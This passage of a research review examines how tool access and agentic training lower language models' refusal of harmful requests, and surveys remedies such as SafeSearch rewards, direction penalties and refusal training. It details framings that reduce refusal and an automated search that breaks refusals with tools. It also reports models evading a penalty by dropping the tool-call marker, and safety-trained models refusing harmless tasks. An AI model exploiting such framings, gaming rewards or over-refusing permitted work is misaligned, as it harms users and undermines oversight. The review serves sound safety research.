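If agentic training weakens refusal in general, the trained model should also refuse less in plain chat, without tools or agent instructions. The main studies did not test this. Hahm and colleagues gave their models agent tasks, and Yang and colleagues measured refusal with a prompt that explains how to search. Zhan and colleagues tested refusal in plain chat only before training. Shao and colleagues used only an agent benchmark to test AgentGen, the model trained on planning tasks.

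The nearest evidence comes from Absolute-Zero, a set of models that learn by inventing coding problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues found that, after this training, the models gave fewer safe responses to HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. In the 7-billion-parameter models, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, unlike the sudden loss that Qi and colleagues saw in Llama-2. But Absolute-Zero models are not tool-using agents, and their training started from Qwen's base and coding models rather than its standard chat models, so they probably refused less to begin with.

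Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for the missing test, since its refusals of harmful web tasks fell sharply after agentic training. Researchers could give the original and tuned versions the same harmful requests in plain chat and check whether the tuned version refuses less often there too.

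## The second explanation: requests are treated differently when tools are present

An agent may carry out harmful tasks even if training has left its tendency to refuse intact. According to the changed-framing explanation, a model with tools still recognises harm, but whether it refuses depends on the setting. It may therefore refuse a request in chat but carry out the same request when it is given as a task with tools. This explains the effects of agentic fine-tuning only if the training creates or strengthens this dependence on the setting.

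Three studies from autumn 2026 provide direct evidence that models recognise harm when they have tools and that refusal depends on the setting. The claim about training has much less support, because none of the three compared a model before and after agentic training.

### Five versions of the same request

Kumar and colleagues could not tell which part of their browser setup had weakened refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* adds the parts of an agent's setting one at a time. The researchers gave eight open models harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark. The request itself stayed the same, but they varied the instructions and tools around it to make five versions:

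1. In the chat version, the system prompt describes a helpful assistant and the user asks for an answer in plain English.
2. The agent-wording version describes an autonomous assistant that should call tools whenever it can, but it lists no tools.
3. The next version lists seven general tools, such as one for sending email, and the functions that the harmful task needs. It omits the instruction to call tools, and the user still asks for plain English.
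4. The fourth version is the same, except that the system prompt again includes the instruction to call tools.
5. In the last version, the user also tells the model to carry out the request by calling tools.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent wording | Tools listed, no instruction to call them | Tools listed, with instruction | User says to act |
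|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
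| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate dropped the most. The model refused 94.1% of the requests in chat and 96.3% with agent wording alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When the prompt also listed tools, the rate fell to 39.5%, even though the user still wanted a written answer. Telling the model to act lowered the rate further, to 9.6%.

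The system prompt's instruction to call tools accounts for about 16 points of the 57-point drop. Without that instruction, the model refused 55.1% of requests when it could see the tools. But wording that included the same instruction did not lower refusal when there were no tools to call.

All eight models refused less often when the prompt listed tools, and even less often when the user told them to act. Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted the size of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often than the 70-billion-parameter version in chat, but only about a sixth as often when told to act.

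Kumar and colleagues found that imitation tools barely changed refusal. Their result may differ because they tested mostly large commercial models. Takehi and colleagues proposed context dilution as a cause of weaker refusal. It cannot fully explain the drop here, because refusal fell in the model's first response, before any tool results could make the request less prominent.

Testing only the first response may exaggerate the danger for some models. When the researchers let the models work through whole tasks, Llama-3.1-8B ended 32% of them with a refusal, compared with 7.5% in the matching single-response test. For the other seven models, the two rates differed by no more than about 7 percentage points.

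### Refusing or being unable to act

The AgentHarm requests are for actions, which a model without tools can't perform. Models may therefore have refused some of them in chat because they couldn't carry them out, rather than because the requests were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B also refused about 32% of the benchmark's harmless requests in chat, and it gave no reason in more than two-thirds of its refusals of harmful ones.

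A stricter count includes only the chat refusals that mention harm. By that count, Llama-3.1-8B refused 29% of harmful requests in chat, still three times its rate when told to act. In seven of the eight models, the strict chat rate is higher than the ordinary rate when told to act. The exception is Llama-3.1-70B, which gave refusals mentioning harm to only about 18% of the requests in chat. The apparent drop in its refusal rate, from 89% in chat to 61% when told to act, is therefore less certain.

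The researchers also scored the two settings differently. A judge model classified the chat answers, while a program checked whether the model had called a function needed for the harmful task. This makes the exact size of each drop uncertain, but the drops in most models are probably too large for scoring differences to explain.

A smaller experiment used 250 scenarios about private information. The system prompt prohibited the model from disclosing this information to unauthorised people. With the same system prompt in both settings, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of requests to disclose it when answering in prose, but only 0.4% when told to use a communication tool. The refusal rate of gpt-oss-20b fell much less, from 34.0% to 29.6%, which could be chance.

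### A higher threshold for refusal

The researchers next tested whether tools stopped the models from recognising harm. They recorded each model's activations just before its response and found the direction that best separated the average harmful request from the average harmless one. A request's position along this direction gives a harm reading, *s*. The researchers measured how well the reading worked by its AUC, or area under the curve:

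$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s_{\text{harmful}}>s_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the readings separate the two groups perfectly.

Directions built from the chat prompts had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.95 in chat and 0.76 to 0.91 with tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.95 in chat to 0.81 with tools, but a direction built from the tool prompts reached 0.89. Harm was therefore still detectable in a model that refused fewer than one in ten harmful requests. Hahm and colleagues had already found, using probes, that harm also stays detectable after agentic fine-tuning.

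The relationship between harm readings and refusal changed when tools were present. For each model and setting, the researchers estimated the reading at which the model had a 50% chance of refusing. This threshold was higher with tools in every model. In chat, five of the eight models had thresholds below the readings of all the harmful requests, so they would usually refuse even the mildest ones. With tools, their thresholds were within the range of these readings, so they refused mainly the requests with high readings.

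Suppose ten harmful requests have readings of 1 through 10. A model with a threshold of 0.5 in chat would refuse all ten. If its threshold with tools were 7.5, it would refuse only three, even though the readings were the same.

The difference was largest for requests that looked least harmful. In the third of requests with the lowest harmfulness readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. The gap was smaller in the third with the highest readings, but it shrank least in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused few requests of any kind when told to act.

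Two results make it harder to separate recognition of harm from refusal. Tools lowered most harm readings, but the activations shifted by similar amounts along random directions, so the change was not specific to harm. The harm direction was also close to the refusal direction in the models, so the reading may partly measure an inclination to refuse. The threshold is a description of behaviour, and the researchers did not find a mechanism that sets it.

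They did find that partly different neurons contribute to the harm reading in chat and with tools. In seven models, disabling the neurons most important in chat lowered the chat reading more than disabling those most important with tools, and the reverse was true for the reading with tools. This did not hold consistently for gpt-oss-20b, which has a different architecture, or for the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Safety training in chat might therefore not affect everything that matters for tool calls, though the experiment did not test this.

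Refusals were also easier to break with tools. The researchers took requests that each model had refused in both settings, added meaningless text, and used an automatic search to find changes to that text that would make the model comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke 83% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with tools and none in chat. Refusals were easier to break with tools in all seven models tested, but the test used only 8 to 12 requests per model.

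All eight models were finished releases, and the researchers say they can't determine whether pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training or some combination caused the difference.

### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* follows individual requests from one setting to the other. Its researchers gave five models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. A program checked for unsafe calls, such as retrieving protected patient data or starting a transfer without approval. The main measure counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

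$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{all requests refused in chat}}$$

The table gives this measure in the fourth column. The last column follows from the other three by arithmetic.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
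| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

When given tools, the models made unsafe calls on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. But Llama and Gemma made unsafe calls about half as often on requests they had refused in chat as on the others. For Qwen, the difference was small.

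Command R's rate is low mostly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tool access, because the wording changed too. The versions with tools included instructions to use particular tools, while the chat versions had no references to tools. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole difference to the tools.

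Adding explicit safety rules to the system prompt also reduced unsafe calls. Among requests that Llama had refused in chat, 37% led to unsafe calls with a neutral prompt, compared with 11% with the safety rules. For Gemma, the share fell from 25% to 3%. Both models could evidently refuse more often with tools than they did under the neutral prompt.

### Restoring the refusal signal

The same researchers tested whether tools cause unsafe calls by weakening the model's refusal signal. They measured the signal as the position of the model's activations along a direction that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. A weaker signal predicted unsafe calls with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, meaning that a response with an unsafe call had a weaker signal than a response without one about 76% to 86% of the time.

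A signal can predict unsafe calls without causing them, so the researchers tested causation by running the models with tools while resetting the signal to its value for the matching chat request. If a weak signal were the main cause, resetting it should have prevented most unsafe calls.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Model called a tool safely | Model called no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
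| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

The last two columns split the prevented calls by what the model did instead, so they add up to the second column apart from rounding. Qwen made about 150 unsafe calls in 300 attempts. Restoring the signal prevented about 36 of them, and in most of those cases Qwen made no tool call. Of the calls the five models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses.

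Gemma is the exception in effect size, but it made only about 40 unsafe calls before the intervention, and when the intervention prevented one, Gemma almost always made no call at all. Llama's result is also uncertain, because its rate of unsafe calls before the intervention was 61% in this experiment but 29% in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Llama is still informative because its refusal signal was about as strong with tools as in chat. Differences in the signal predicted which requests would lead to unsafe calls, but a weaker signal can't explain why Llama refused in chat and acted with tools. A higher threshold for refusal could explain this, because the same signal would then lead to refusal less often.

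Restoring the signal could also have had a small effect because the researchers measured the signal poorly. Refusal may depend on several directions, layers or tokens, and they changed only one value. In four of the five models, the chosen direction failed a standard check, which requires that removing it has little effect on answers to harmless requests. The experiment shows that restoring this signal does not prevent most unsafe calls in most models, but refusal as a whole may still be weaker when tools are present.

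### Which part of a request affects the tool call

If a model recognises harm when it has tools, changing the harmful part of a request should change whether it calls a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested this on seven open models that had a single tool, which opens a web page. The request included the page's address, but the model could not see the page until it called the tool.

The researchers divided each of 147 harmful requests into three parts: the topic, the requested operation, and a detail about how to answer. In a request to explain how to produce a controlled substance step by step, the topic is the substance, the operation is explaining how to produce it, and "step by step" is the detail. GPT-4o wrote versions with a neutral topic, a neutral operation such as "discuss", or no detail. The eight possible combinations make up a factorial experiment, in which each part varies independently.

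The table gives the average share of requests for which the models called the tool.

| Topic | Operation | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Original | Neutral | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Neutral | Original | 74.0% | 70.6% |
| Original | Original | 66.3% | 48.8% |

To find the effect of the operation, the researchers averaged over the versions of the other two parts:

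$$\frac{86.3+84.8+83.3+81.6}{4}-\frac{74.0+66.3+70.6+48.8}{4}\approx 19$$

Making the operation neutral therefore raised tool calling by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The operation also had the largest effect in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 23 to 51 points.

These averages don't show how the parts interact. A harmful topic lowered tool calling by less than 2 points when the operation was neutral, but by 22 points with the original operation and detail. The models therefore seem to respond mostly to the combination of a dangerous subject and a request to do something harmful with it, rather than to dangerous words alone.

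A second test supports this. The researchers kept the harmful topics and page addresses but asked for something protective or educational. Six models called the tool for at least 99.7% of these requests. The seventh, Mistral-7B, did so for only 33%, but it rarely called the tool for harmful requests either. It was also the only model that called the tool less often when the operation was neutralised, with a drop of 6 points.

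The experiment doesn't prove that harmfulness itself caused the 19-point difference. Replacing "explain how to produce" with "discuss" also changes the wording and how practical the request is, and may make the sentence less natural. The researchers say that people would need to write closely matched pairs of requests to separate these effects.

Even so, the results make it unlikely that models ignore harm once they have a tool. The average model still called the tool for almost half of the original harmful requests, which suggests that it often notices the difference but doesn't refuse. About a third of harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, a combination that Cartagena and Teixeira also found in commercial models.

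### Directions that affect tool calls

*Before Retrieval Begins* also looks for the effect of the requested operation in the models' activations. The researchers found one direction that separated requests with the original operation from requests with a neutral one, and another that separated harmful requests for which the model called the tool from those for which it did not. The two directions were broadly opposite in every model, with cosines from −0.44 to −0.95, so activations typical of a harmful operation were also typical of not calling the tool.

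The researchers then removed the operation direction while the models handled requests that had not been used to find it. If the direction restrained tool use, removing it should increase the number of harmful calls. It did in four of the seven models, by 2 to 9.5 percentage points more than removing a random direction. The effects in the other three could be due to chance.

A supplementary analysis found increases of 13 to 51 points in five models, but it used the same requests to choose the direction and to measure its effect, so the smaller figures are the better estimate. In Mistral-7B, removing the direction also increased tool calls for requests with a neutral operation, so the direction does not control only harmful actions.

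A further test links written refusal to the tool call. The researchers identified a refusal direction from responses without tools, then used activation steering to strengthen it as the model decided whether to call the tool. Compared with steering along a random direction, this reduced harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3-8B and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The other three models gave no usable result, either because the random direction already had the largest effect the test could measure or because the model rarely called the tool even without steering.

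Written refusal and tool calls are therefore closely connected in some models and only loosely in others. This fits the view that refusal depends on the setting, but a single explanation may not fit every model. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model, so effect sizes are not directly comparable between models.

### Does agentic training cause the difference?

The strongest evidence that training widens the gap between settings comes from reinforcement learning for search. Yang and colleagues found that this training made the model's search queries more harmful when it had to search first, but barely changed ordinary refusal scores. However, they did not test whether the trained models would refuse less in plain chat.

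Separating the explanations requires testing the same model in four conditions, in chat and with tools, both before and after agentic training. The next table shows which of these conditions each study tested. Finished models are listed as "after" training, on the assumption that their developers had already taught them to use tools.

| Study | Before, chat | Before, tools | After, chat | After, tools |
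|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Zhan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| *Behavior Beyond Text* | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Takehi and colleagues | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| *Before Retrieval Begins* | – | – | – | Yes |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | – | – | – | Yes |

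None of these studies filled all four cells. Zhan and colleagues came closest, but they did not test the trained model in chat. The compliance rates below are invented to show why that cell matters.

| What happened (invented rates of harmful compliance) | Before, chat | Before, tools | After, chat | After, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training weakened refusal everywhere | 5% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
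| Training weakened refusal only with tools | 5% | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| The gap existed before training and did not change | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% |

The lost-refusal explanation predicts the first row, and the changed-framing explanation predicts the second if training is responsible. A study that didn't test the trained model in chat would find 5%, 25% and 45% in both cases. In the third row, refusal depends on the setting but training has no effect, so this pattern can't explain why compliance rises after agentic fine-tuning.

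The useful quantity is the difference between the training effect with tools and the training effect in chat:

$$\big(H_{\text{after, tools}}-H_{\text{before, tools}}\big)-\big(H_{\text{after, chat}}-H_{\text{before, chat}}\big)$$

*H* is the rate of harmful compliance. With the invented numbers, the result is 0 in the first row, 20 points in the second and 0 in the third. Both explanations could also be partly right. If compliance rose from 5% to 15% in chat and from 25% to 45% with tools, the result would be 10 points.

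For the comparison to work, researchers would have to use the same requests throughout. They would also have to count attempts rather than completed tasks, because otherwise a model that had only become more skilled with tools could look as if it refused less often. And they would need to start with a model with little or no previous tool training, or the "before" results would already include some of the effect.

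Even all four compliance rates might not be enough to settle the question, because a model can have a much larger margin of safety in chat. Suppose that harm readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that the model refuses every request above its threshold. Before training, its threshold is −3 in chat and 4 with tools, so it complies with none of the requests in chat and 40% with tools. If training raises both thresholds by 2, to −1 and 6, the model still complies with none of the requests in chat but now complies with 60% of them when it has tools.

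These numbers are also invented, but the problem is realistic, since five of the eight models in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* had chat thresholds below all the harmful requests. In the example, training weakened refusal equally in both settings, but judging by the compliance rates, it seems to have weakened refusal only with tools. Researchers could avoid this mistake by adding milder requests that the model sometimes refuses in chat, then comparing how far training moves the threshold in each setting.

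## Keeping safety during agentic training

Several research groups have tried to keep models safe during agentic training without establishing why this training makes them less safe. Some added safety to the training reward. Others taught models to refuse harmful tasks involving tools, because earlier safety training had consisted mostly of chat. One method cut a search agent's harmful answers by more than 90% without changing its accuracy. However, the main experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and only one of these experiments tested whether the added safety survives later training.

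### Rewarding safe answers and safe searches

Reinforcement learning for search normally uses only harmless questions, so it never rewards a safe response to a harmful request. In their SafeSearch method, Zhan and colleagues added 12,204 harmful requests from the WildTeaming collection to the usual 79,168 factual questions, so about 13% of the training examples were harmful. They shuffled the two kinds together because earlier work had found that a separate safety training stage at the end can make a model less capable.

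The reward for factual questions is the same as in ordinary search training. For a harmful request, a judge model decides whether the final answer is safe and, if so, how helpful it is:

$$s_{\text{final}}=\begin{cases}-1.5 & \text{if the answer is unsafe}\\ H\in\{1,2,3,4\} & \text{if the answer is safe}\end{cases}$$

A high *H* requires something useful and harmless, such as an explanation of the law or a safer alternative, so a bare refusal earns less than a constructive one. The judge also labels each search query *q<sub>t</sub>*. A safe query has a value *v* of 1 and an unsafe one a value of −3.5. For a well-formatted response, the full reward is

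$$r_{\text{safety}}=0.5\left[s_{\text{final}}+0.01\sum_{t=1}^{n}0.9^{\,t-1}\,v(q_t)\right]$$

where *n* is the number of queries, at most three. Suppose that an agent makes a safe query and then an unsafe one, and gives a safe answer with a helpfulness of 3. The queries contribute 0.01 × (1 − 0.9 × 3.5) = −0.0215, so the reward is 0.5 × (3 − 0.0215) ≈ 1.49. With an unsafe answer, it would be about −0.76. The safety of the answer therefore affects the reward roughly a hundred times as much as the safety of one query.

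The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained with PPO, including versions trained without parts of the reward. Helpfulness is the average *H* of the safe answers.

| Training | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | Helpfulness, RRB | Searched, RRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.55 | 72.8% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.69 | 21.8% |
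| No query reward | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.42 | 41.9% |
| No helpfulness reward | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.81 | 31.9% |
| Neither | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.84 | 15.3% |

SafeSearch cut the harmful rate by 93% to 99%, depending on the test. The agent still answered 54.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several articles, its accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 38.3% after ordinary search training. GRPO worked equally well, with harmful rates of 1% or less on all three tests.

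The method was less effective in the 3-billion-parameter model. Harmful rates fell from 51.4% to 14.3% on RRB and from 63.5% to 15.0% on StrongREJECT, but only from 88.6% to 48.9% on WildTeaming, which also supplied the training requests.

Removing the query reward roughly quadrupled the 7B agent's harmful rate on RRB. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small term, but it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run, because Zhan and colleagues tried several nonzero weights and all did better than a weight of zero. The agent receives the query reward as soon as it finishes a query, which may make it easier to learn which words earned the reward.

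However, the query reward made no such difference without the helpfulness reward. An agent trained only on whether its final answers were safe was about as harmless as the full SafeSearch agent, but its safe answers were much less helpful. Most of the safety therefore came from including harmful requests and penalising unsafe answers. Rewarding helpfulness made some answers riskier, and the query reward removed most of that added risk.

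The SafeSearch agent also became safer partly by searching less. On StrongREJECT, it ran searches for 4.9% of harmful requests, compared with 68.6% after ordinary search training. The query reward may contribute to this, because the penalty for an unsafe query is 3.5 times the reward for a safe one. If a query has a probability *p* of being safe, its expected reward is *p* − 3.5(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 78%, so the agent does better not to search when a request is doubtful.

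The SafeSearch agent gave harmful answers far less often than even the plain Qwen chat model without search, so the new safety training may have outweighed the damage from search training without preventing it. The results may look somewhat better than they would in other settings, because the judge that supplied the rewards also scored the tests, and the agents could search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

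### Penalising a harmful direction

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the damage without using any harmful requests in training. They had found that search training moves a model's activations along a direction associated with harmful queries, so they subtracted a penalty for pointing that way:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\ \hat{\mathbf{h}}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}\big)$$

Here **d̂** is the harmful direction and **ĥ** is the activation at the marker that opens a search query, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product, the projection, is positive when the activation points toward the harmful direction and negative when it points away. The max function turns negative values into zero, so safer queries get no bonus. The researchers tried three values of λ and chose 16.

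Suppose the model makes four attempts at a harmless question. Two are correct and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. Without the penalty, GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.87. Now suppose one correct attempt has a projection of 0.04, about the average among penalised queries, and the others have no penalty. Its penalty is 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, so its reward falls to 0.36. The mean reward becomes 0.34 and the standard deviation 0.47. The penalised attempt now has an advantage of 0.04, while the other correct attempt has 1.40. The update therefore reinforces almost exclusively the safer of the two correct attempts.

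To compute the penalty, a frozen copy of the original chat model reads the text up to the start of the query. The internal activations of the model in training don't enter the calculation, so it can avoid the penalty only by writing different text. The penalty depends on the question and the reasoning before the search, but not the query itself, so a model could in principle write harmless reasoning and then a harmful query.

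Harmless questions are enough for this training because some of them fall slightly on the harmful side of the direction, including 9.7% of Qwen's training queries and 13.6% of Llama's. In Qwen, about 65% of the queries incurred a penalty during the first 25 steps, but fewer than 1% did by step 50. The model also applied what it learned to harmful requests, where it began to search for the "consequences of" or "preventions of" the crime. Ordinary search training also seems to spread from harmless questions to harmful ones, but with the opposite result.

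Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the training worked about as well as using harmless questions alone. Training only on harmful requests, with the penalty but no reward for correct answers, failed. The model either stopped searching or searched for the word "query".

The researchers also tried the penalty with a random direction, and it had no effect on safety. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the penalty works only with the right direction. All 30,016 training queries had negative projections on the random direction, so the max function set every penalty to zero. If the researchers had reversed the direction, every projection would have been positive and every query would have received a penalty. A better control would be an unrelated direction that penalises about as many queries as the harmful direction does.

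The test of the remedy used the cue that makes a model search before it can refuse. The table compares the safety scores (100 is safest) of the original chat models with those of models trained using GRPO and the penalty.

| Model and measure, with the cue | Original chat model | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, refusal | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Qwen-7B, answer safety | 74.8 | 74.3 |
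| Qwen-7B, query safety | 37.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3B, refusal | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3B, answer safety | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3B, query safety | 22.5 | 24.8 |

Yang and colleagues are roughly right that the penalty restores the original models' safety, but with the cue those models' queries were already unsafe, and search training had made them only slightly worse. The penalty therefore seems to prevent a loss of perhaps 10 points, and query safety remains far below 100.

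Yang and colleagues also did not test the penalty against other ways of eliciting harmful searches. For Qwen, they had even used the cue to help define the direction. The penalty might work less well against an attack that is unrelated to the cue or designed to get around the penalty. But it adds only 0.3% to the computation in each training step, so a developer could easily combine it with a method such as SafeSearch.

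### Refusals in plain text

*Before Retrieval Begins* uses a simpler remedy, plain-text refusal training. It trains each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. This should reduce harmful tool calls if writing a refusal and withholding a call depend on the same tendency.

They then gave the models the web-page tool and 296 new harmful requests. As a control, they asked the models to summarise the same pages. Before training, the models called the tool for at least 95% of these summary requests.

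| Model | Called the tool for harmful requests | Called the tool for harmless requests, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% |

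The first three models made fewer harmful calls but still made harmless ones often. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, so they would look perfectly safe in a test that used only harmful requests. Qwen had the opposite failure and kept repeating the tokens that begin a tool call. Llama-3.2-3B was in between, making far fewer harmful calls but also about a fifth fewer harmless ones.

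Among the three successful models, the training helped most in Mistral-Nemo, less in Hermes and least in Llama-3.1-8B. Strengthening the refusal direction had helped them in the same order. With so few models, the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a quick steering test might predict where plain-text training will help.

The failures may result from the training procedure rather than the idea. Each of the seven models was trained only once, with the same learning rate and number of passes over the data. A lower learning rate or fewer passes might have preserved tool use in Granite and Mistral-7B. The successful models still called the tool for between 28% and 51% of the harmful requests.

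### Refusals on tool tasks

A model is less likely to forget how to use tools if its refusal training includes tool use. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, built a dataset on this principle. They believe that agents comply with harmful tasks because earlier safety training covered requests for information but not requests for action. Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's chat-based training.

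The dataset starts from 240 abstract sequences of up to five actions that could form part of a crime, such as searching the web, downloading a file and running it. Several tools can perform each action, so a sequence of three actions with four tools for each has 4³ = 64 versions. A language model turned these versions into harmful instructions. It also wrote harmless instructions from the same sequences, along with borderline ones such as legitimate security tests. Because the harmful and harmless instructions involve similar actions, a model can't learn to refuse just by recognising certain tools.

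Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals of harmful tasks, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless tasks in a simulated environment. The researchers discarded examples in which a model gave the wrong kind of response. They also added 4,010 examples from two public tool-use collections, for a total of 18,749.

Three models trained on this data were tested on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks and 176 similar harmless ones. The score is the average degree of task completion, including refused tasks.

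| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Score on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 67.4% → 10.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 41.9% → 6.7% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 21.7% → 5.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

All three models refused far more harmful tasks, and two of them also became better at harmless ones. Functionary's developers had already tuned it from Llama-3.1-8B to use tools, so its result shows that refusal training can work after agentic fine-tuning. However, the model then declined one in eight harmless tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which supplied the refusals for the dataset, refused 86.4% of the harmful tasks and 15.9% of the harmless ones.

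Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen without parts of the training data to see which parts mattered. Without the harmless instructions, its score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%, and it refused more of them. Without the harmful instructions, most of its refusals disappeared, and its score on harmful tasks returned to near its level before training. This second run was ordinary agentic fine-tuning on benign data, so the refusals come from the harmful examples and not from better tool use.

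Stronger safety measures can still make the model refuse too many harmless tasks. When the researchers gave the trained Qwen model an additional instruction to refuse harmful requests, it refused 97.2% of the harmful tasks but also 29.0% of the harmless ones.

The AgentHarm test uses direct requests, so it does not measure how the trained models would respond to attempts to disguise a harmful purpose. The training requests and tools are also synthetic. At least two of three human annotators accepted 93 of the 100 instructions checked as valid, so the quality is fairly good, but real users may phrase harmful tasks differently.

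In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, such as deleting a directory. When the agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user answered yes or no at random. For sensitive actions, the agent earned a reward only if it asked first and then followed the answer.

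For malicious requests, Sha and colleagues at first penalised any output containing the tool-call marker. The models learned to attempt calls without the marker, so the researchers added a classifier that checks for a clear refusal. The agent now earns the reward only if it refuses and makes no call.

The next table compares the original models with models trained on threats from users alone and models trained on threats from both users and tools. ASB is a public test of threats to agents, and a higher score is safer. BFCL and BFCL-Live measure how accurately a model makes harmless function calls.

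| Model | ASB | Own test, malicious requests | BFCL | BFCL-Live | Own test, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 15.3 | 0.9 | 95.3 | 75.2 | 56.0 |
| 7B, user threats | 69.9 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 54.7 | 97.0 |
| 7B, user and tool threats | 50.1 | 99.9 | 91.3 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| 14B, original | 31.9 | 5.6 | 95.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| 14B, user threats | 88.8 | 97.3 | 68.5 | 32.2 | 92.5 |
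| 14B, user and tool threats | 43.5 | 99.2 | 67.3 | 42.2 | 94.6 |

Sha and colleagues conclude that the training preserves usefulness, but it did so only on their own test. On BFCL-Live, accuracy fell by 20 points in the 7B model and by 33 to 43 points in the 14B model. Safety also improved less on ASB than on the researchers' own malicious requests, especially for agents trained on both kinds of threat. The models probably learned behaviour that fits the training tasks better than tasks in general.

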